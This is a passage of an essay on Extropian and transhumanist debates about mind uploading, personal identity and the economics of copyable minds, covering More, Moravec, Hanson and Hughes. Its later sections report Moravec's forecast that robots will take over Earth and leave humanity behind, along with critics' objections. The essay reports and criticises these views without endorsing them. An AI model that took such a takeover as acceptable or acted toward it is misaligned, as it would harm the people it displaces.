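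Those answers help decide which of the two is the patient, but the patient is more likely to ask whether they will experience anything after the operation. A follower of Parfit has to say that there is no further fact of this kind to worry about, either here or in ordinary life. The objection fails if that is right, but if it is wrong, calling the upload a continuer does not answer the patient's question.

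The Extropians argued over the same point on their email list in November 1996. David Musick (1996) maintained that a mind is a computation, so it could stop for a million years, resume where it left off and still be the same stream of consciousness. James Rogers (1996), in *Re: Uploading*, replied that this showed only that the upload was equivalent to the original. Two copies of Microsoft Word in the same state are still two copies, and the operating system distinguishes them by their location in memory. Rogers admitted that a program moved to a new location could not detect the move, but held that it would be a different instance. By that standard, a mind running on the kind of computer Moravec had described, which shifts running programs between processors, would become a different person many times a second.

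David Ross thought that staying awake during an upload could reassure a person that they would survive it. In his 1992 article for *Extropy*, tiny machines enter the bloodstream and replace each neuron with an artificial equivalent while its neighbours keep working. If the person is unconscious, Ross wrote, "there is no way for a person looking forward" to the procedure to be sure of surviving. This was a problem for cryonicists, who would be unconscious for decades. John Filiss, who quoted the remark in *Uploading*, an undated essay now in The Anarchist Library, pointed out that being awake does not prove survival either. The replacements send the same signals as the neurons did, so a patient would feel fine whether the transfer was succeeding or killing them. Filiss was right, and his point applies equally to Moravec's patient with the button.

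Filiss also attacked pattern identity. Moravec had argued that the body's matter changes while the pattern stays. Filiss answered that the pattern changes too, as when someone loses a thousand neurons to drugs but remains the same person. This is a fair objection to Moravec's wording, but More's chains of connectedness allow for such changes. Filiss's other main complaint was that Moravec had confused a thing with its symbol. Printers can reproduce "I am not jelly" endlessly, but the thinking that led Moravec to write it happened once. More would reply with functionalism, the theory that a belief is whatever plays a certain role among a mind's inputs, other states and behaviour. On that theory, a running upload would have beliefs, whereas a printed sentence only expresses one. More relied on functionalism without proving it, but Filiss gave little reason for his claim that identity is "unique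 and inviolate", and he allowed that computers might think and that copies of people were feasible.

James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, raised a different difficulty in *The Illusiveness of Immortality* (2004). He suggested that the longer we live, the more clearly we will see that there is no self living our lives. If so, people who accept Parfit's theory have undermined the thing they hoped to preserve. Parfit's own reaction lends this some support, because his theory made his death seem less bad to him. In his third chapter, More had already answered Parfit. He argued that nobody concluded they had never been alive when biologists gave up the idea of a vital force, and that people who stop believing in an unchanging self likewise still have the desires, values and goals they cared about all along.

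This works well for a life of eighty years but is less convincing for one of eight thousand, because More held that a person could survive even if connectedness eventually fell to zero, and by then none of those desires, values and goals need remain. He conceded that valuing the whole of a very long life might make little sense, and suggested caring about the longest stretch that people can now imagine, which might disappoint someone who wanted to live forever.

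Moravec took pattern identity further than More would accept. Moravec had noted in 1986 that it had "clear dualistic implications", since a mind that can move between machines is in some sense independent of all of them. He had also imagined encoding the same mind in very different ways, and by 1997 he had apparently stopped setting any limit on what counts as an encoding. That February, More (1997) told the list in *Re: Platonic materialism* about a conversation the two had just had at a conference. By More's account, Moravec now believed that any object, such as a wall or a coffee cup, contains a mind under some clever enough interpretation, even if people could never discover the interpretation or talk to the mind. He considered cryonics pointless and now thought the same of uploading, presumably because the minds they were meant to save would exist anyway.

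More's dissertation contained a possible answer. An interpretation of the coffee cup that yields Hans Moravec does not derive from Moravec's life, just as Tipler's duplicate of Bacon does not derive from Bacon's, so Moravec would not survive through it. More did not make this argument in his post. He said he would like to write a rebuttal once Moravec's next book appeared, called the position suicidal, and added that he would "hate to see Moravec perish by taking distorted abstractions too seriously".

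## What would become of humans among uploads and intelligent machines?

An upload would need a computer to run on and a way to pay for it. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec expected robots to settle space and compete there for matter, using it at ever finer scales until nearly all of it was devoted to computing. Descendants of today's chess and engineering programs would run on this vast network alongside uploaded people, and all of them would trade what they produced for memory and computing time. Some would turn raw matter into more computing hardware, while others would design better hardware, broker deals, run banks or make art. Those that could not cover their costs would shrink and disappear or merge with others, much as companies do.

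Uploaded humans would start at a disadvantage because they would need simulated bodies. People in a sensory deprivation tank begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours, so Moravec thought an upload would need at least the illusion of a body to stay sane. He allowed 10¹⁵ bits for the mind and a thousand times as much for the body and its immediate surroundings, for a total of about 10¹⁸ bits per person. On these figures, 99.9% of an upload's memory would go to things that an equally intelligent program could mostly do without. The solar system could hold 10³⁰ cities of a million uploads each if every 100 of its atoms stored one bit, but an upload would still have to outbid its competitors for a share of that memory.

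The body would also slow the upload down. A chess program works from a compact mathematical description of the position, with no picture of a board or carved pieces. An upload would have to see data as books or treasure chests and accounts as piles of coins, then work out what they meant. Moravec compared the upload to someone in a deep-diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

To save money, the upload could first replace its simulated body, and the parts of its mind that interpret the senses, with simpler programs that produced roughly the same experience. It would still see colours and faces, but only the details it noticed. This would leave it behind the AIs, so it would buy programs from them to replace its inner thought processes one by one. Moravec admired the clarity of the resulting mind, but said it "could in no sense be considered any longer human". A few people might avoid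 this by selling human-flavoured art.

This argument depends on the upload having to earn a living. If computing became a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, as Moravec expected, then after twenty years an upload could afford a body for what its mind alone had cost at the start. An upload with modest savings might then keep its body indefinitely. Moravec's conclusion follows only if faster minds keep bidding up the price of computing, or take computing power from those who use it badly.

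### Merged memories

In *After Life*, Moravec described uploads giving up their old selves even without financial pressure. An upload thinking a thousand times faster than before would quickly get bored, so it would first edit its capacity for boredom. It would then need more short-term memory for its longer trains of thought, and more long-term memory because a month would feel like most of a century.

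Copies of the same person could later merge their memories, with labels to show which body each event had happened to. Different people could merge selected memories too. Nobody could carry all of civilisation's knowledge, so everyone would keep exchanging their own skills for better ones, and would end up remembering mostly other people's experiences. Moravec wrote that life, death and identity would "lose their present meaning" as fragments of minds combined and separated. He saw a precedent in sex, which makes each animal a temporary combination of genes and shuffles them again in the next generation.

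More's theory of the self requires overlapping chains of strong psychological connection for a person to survive, but it allows every original trait to disappear. An upload would therefore have a fair chance of surviving if it replaced its faculties one at a time, because each day's mind would connect strongly with the next, but not if it replaced its whole mind at once. More would not have cared whether the result was human, as Extropians hoped to outgrow being human anyway. The days would presumably be days of the upload's own experience, and at a thousand times human speed each would last less than a minute and a half. An upload could then change beyond recognition in an afternoon and still count as the same person.

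Programs bought from an AI raise a further difficulty, because More wanted the earlier person to help explain what the later one is like, and the contents of these programs come from somebody else. That alone can't end a person's identity, since someone who learns French from a textbook remains the same person. A purchase that alters what the upload wants is more serious, because More gave special weight to values and projects. He had trusted people to choose ideals that suited their present values, whereas Moravec's uploads would choose whatever kept them solvent.

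Merging is harder for More's theory to handle. If two people each contribute half of a new mind, More might call it a continuer of both. If a thousand people each contribute a thousandth, the new mind is not strongly connected to any of them. All thousand would be dead unless they also carried on elsewhere, even though every memory they contributed still existed. Moravec expected most minds to fall between these extremes and to keep changing their membership, and he seems to have been content to stop asking who had survived.

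### Hanson's contract lawyer

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First*, which *Extropy* published the year after Moravec's essay, assumes that designing an intelligence from scratch is harder than copying a brain. Uploads would then have no cleverer programs to compete with. They would also remain psychologically human, because nobody would understand brains well enough to redesign them. Hanson based the assumption on his impressions from nine years of AI research, and admitted that many of his colleagues disagreed. He thanked both Moravec and More for comments on drafts, and said that many of the discussions behind the paper had taken place on the Extropians' list.

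The trouble in this future comes from copying. Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether there are more of her. She would accept an offer to pay for a copy if she thought the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. The copy would need no savings, because a lender could advance the price of its computer and body.

As an invented example, suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and one of them, an upload, would consider life worth living on $10,000, including the loan repayments. She agrees to be copied. The copy reasons as she does and agrees to another, and they keep going until there are so many contract lawyers that the wage falls to about $10,000. By then, human lawyers who need $40,000 to live on have left the trade. There are more contract lawyers than ever, and a large share of them are copies of her.

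Hanson thought a handful of such uploads in each trade would be enough, provided there were too many to agree to keep wages up. He allowed that work needing creativity might suffer if the same person did all of it, and that early uploads with poor bodies would threaten programmers before janitors. A family of copies might also limit its own numbers to recover the cost of its training.

Human nature could change a great deal through selection among copies, even if nobody edited any minds. As wages fell, the people willing to work for the least would leave the most copies. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay. Uploads who copied themselves for pleasure would multiply at first and then run out of money, while those reluctant to copy themselves would fall behind. In the long run, Hanson expected uploads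 to value whatever earned their line of copies the best return. They would spend little on frills and seldom raise children, since copying a trained adult would be cheaper. If a copy failed in business and lost its computer, they would regard this as little worse than forgetting a party where they had been drunk.

Even so, Hanson argued that nearly everyone could benefit. Cheap labour would raise total wealth while lowering the wages of both humans and uploads. A human with shares in the firms that lent to uploads could stop working and keep getting richer. If voters insisted on action, he thought politicians should tax uploads and copies and compensate the losers, rather than ban uploading. A ban would probably only delay uploading until another country went ahead. The delay would make the change more sudden and less equal, because computers would keep improving, and when uploading did arrive,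 billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance.

The weak point is how humans would be compensated. Hanson advised people to spread their investments, save more and perhaps sell shares in their future wages. This advice is of little use to someone who has no savings and whose wages are about to collapse. A tax would help them, but Hanson noted that if each copy of an upload counts as a person, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

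James Hughes called this future a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a 2004 book, and Hanson objected. The two debated it by email in 2006, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the exchange as Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. Hughes saw a radical Social Darwinism in the selection of uploads who would work for almost nothing. He wanted a basic income, limits on copying, and labour laws that might, for example, reserve 30% of an upload's computing time for its own enrichment. Hanson replied that he was making a forecast, not a recommendation. He guessed that an unregulated upload might earn a dollar a year and doubted that any government could raise that above ten dollars. Eugene Leitl, whom Hanson quoted, doubted that anyone could regulate uploads or AIs that didn't want to be regulated.

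Hanson also asked who would count as poor, since a million copies with little money each could make up a very rich family. Hughes at first said that taking from the rich and giving to the poor "will do nicely", but later conceded that he did not know how to count such families and found the prospect troubling. They differed most over the copies that regulation would prevent. Hanson thought each worthwhile life prevented was a loss. Hughes thought that only people who already exist have rights, so he saw nothing wrong with limiting copies to keep wages up.

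### AI came first

Hanson's assumption has turned out to be wrong, because AI has advanced far ahead of brain emulation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates them by how long a person would need for the tasks they can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length of time doubled every four months in METR's original results, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. Meanwhile, the largest nervous system anyone has mapped completely is a fruit fly's. Hanson partly anticipated AI's lead in a footnote, where he wrote that the hardware of 1994 might already be good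 enough for a slow AI contract lawyer.

Much of Hanson's economics still applies, because his argument about copying doesn't depend on whether the worker was ever human. A developer can train a model once and run as many copies as the available computers can hold. Competition should push the price of the model's work down towards the cost of running it, plus something to recover the cost of training. Total output rises, the owners of computers and shares gain, and people who live on their wages may lose. Hanson wrote in another footnote that anyone expecting AI to arrive before uploads should prepare in the same way, by spreading their investments.

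The lawyer's minimum wage does not apply to language models, however, because nobody has to persuade a model that life would be worth living on the pay. Hardware and electricity set the floor instead, and the earnings go to the model's owner. Hanson could say of poor uploads that they preferred many poor copies to one rich one, but this defence applies to AI systems only if they too have lives that can go well or badly. Selection continues, but developers and customers now choose among designs, which need not have values that any human ever held. People who lose their jobs to AI can't yet join the competition by uploading.

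For now, people can look for work that AI does badly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Wages for such work need not fall and could rise, at least until models get better at it. If uploading ever becomes possible, the first uploads will probably enter a market already full of purpose-built programs, a situation much closer to Moravec's description than to Hanson's.

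### Did it matter if humans were left behind?

To support people who lost their jobs, Moravec proposed in *The Age of Robots* that voters tax the robot companies and gradually lower the retirement age towards birth, giving the whole human race a "long, comfortable retirement". Engineers would build laws into the companies' software to keep them obedient. People who wanted to turn themselves into powerful machines would have to leave Earth and give up their vote, pension and police protection in return for a severance payment. Voters might let them hedge by leaving behind one copy, edited to prefer staying. In space they would meet the surviving research divisions of bankrupt robot companies, and anyone who couldn't keep up was "likely to be eaten".

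Moravec did not expect the retirement to last. He told Platt that the machines in space would eventually want the Earth's material too, and that he did not think humanity would survive long after that. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". When Platt called this humanity's demise, Moravec replied that the robots would be "a continuation of us", as children are of their parents, and would be much more likely than children to bring their ancestors back as simulations. He asked whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera".

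He also assured Platt that nobody would force this on people, because they could choose whether to buy a robot cleaner and, later, a cleverer one. But buying a cleaner does not mean agreeing to the end of the human race, which will also affect people who refuse to buy one. When Platt asked about people who didn't like where progress was taking them, Moravec replied that they would get used to it.

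Moravec had put this more harshly to the cultural critic Mark Dery in 1993, in an exchange that Goertzel quotes. When Dery asked about the social and economic effects of robots, Moravec called those effects largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket" and what mattered was what remained in the long run. He asked whether it matters to us now that the dinosaurs died out. Dery said he would not equate failed reptiles with people at the bottom of the economic ladder, and Moravec replied that he would.

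Goertzel took this as an example of how far some Extropians carried their opposition to socialism. That is hard to reconcile with *The Age of Robots*, written the same year, in which Moravec has the state pay everyone a pension. Hughes, a firm supporter of redistribution, credited Moravec with a similar proposal in *Robot*. Moravec seems to have been willing to look after people for a century or so, and untroubled by their disappearing afterwards. In a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s* *Mind Children*, he denied that oblivion awaited us, then described a world in which "the tide of cultural change" had swept the human race away.

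Joseph Weizenbaum's comparison of the book with *Mein Kampf* was unfair if he meant that Moravec wished anyone harm. Moravec wanted the robots to love us. But he told Dery that unhappy lives and horrible deaths have always been part of life on Earth, and that only the outcome counts. Someone who believes this has little reason to object to sacrificing other people for a better outcome, and Weizenbaum could reasonably call that view dangerous.

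Dery's own complaint was about escapism. In the email interview *Building a Progressive, Pragmatic Futurism* (Lovink, 1996), Geert Lovink recalled Dery's phrase for the visions of Vinge, Drexler and Moravec, "a theology of the ejector seat". Dery wanted people to discuss technology in "the noisy, dirty here and now" and not to leave their future to the market. He admitted that he too had dreamed of leaving his body. But he could not forget Platt's novel *The Silicon Man*, in which a man uploaded against his will realises that he will never again physically hold his wife and child. Moravec, in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, treated the body as part of the overhead.

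Goertzel thought Moravec's detachment clashed with More's ideals. More had compared the ideal Extropian to Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, or superior human, but insisted that such a person would "exude benevolence". Goertzel called the contradiction between detachment and benevolence both the movement's core weakness and a main source of its energy. He allowed that Moravec had been playing devil's advocate with Dery. But Goertzel had once suggested on the Extropians' list that compassion was a universal value. He remembered getting some abuse and a few refutations in the style of Ayn Rand before members resumed their earlier conversation. He left when his free month ran out, so he saw only a brief sample of their views.

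More had a better answer available than benevolence, which was that people should become the superior beings themselves. The Extropians' definition of their values, as Goertzel quotes it, includes a desire "to direct oneself" in pursuing self-transformation. Under this ideal, anyone who wants to keep up with the machines can, and nobody has to rely on their kindness. But it doesn't help people who can't afford to transform themselves or don't want to. It also assumes that people will be free to decide what they turn into, whereas Moravec and Hanson, both writing in More's magazine, expected competition to determine much of that.

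Moravec's prediction that machines would replace us does not seem to have made him unwelcome on the list. In 1997 Leitl forwarded Easton's review without comment. Easton observed that readers of science fiction found such ideas enchanting while others found them terrifying, and he sided with Moravec. In 2001 another member, J. R. Molloy, posted frontwheeldrive's *Robots Rising* (2001), an interview whose introduction reported Moravec's view that a world run by robots was inevitable and "won't be so bad".

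People in the AI industry still confuse the two futures Moravec offered, in which machines succeed us or we become machines. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a dinner in Silicon Valley, where the host told guests who worked in AI that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload themselves instead. But an upload is supposed to be the same person, so uploading yourself doesn't produce a child. Moravec might have commented on this, but by 2026 he had been publicly silent for almost two decades, according to *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list the writer Gwern drew up that year for another journalist's interview.
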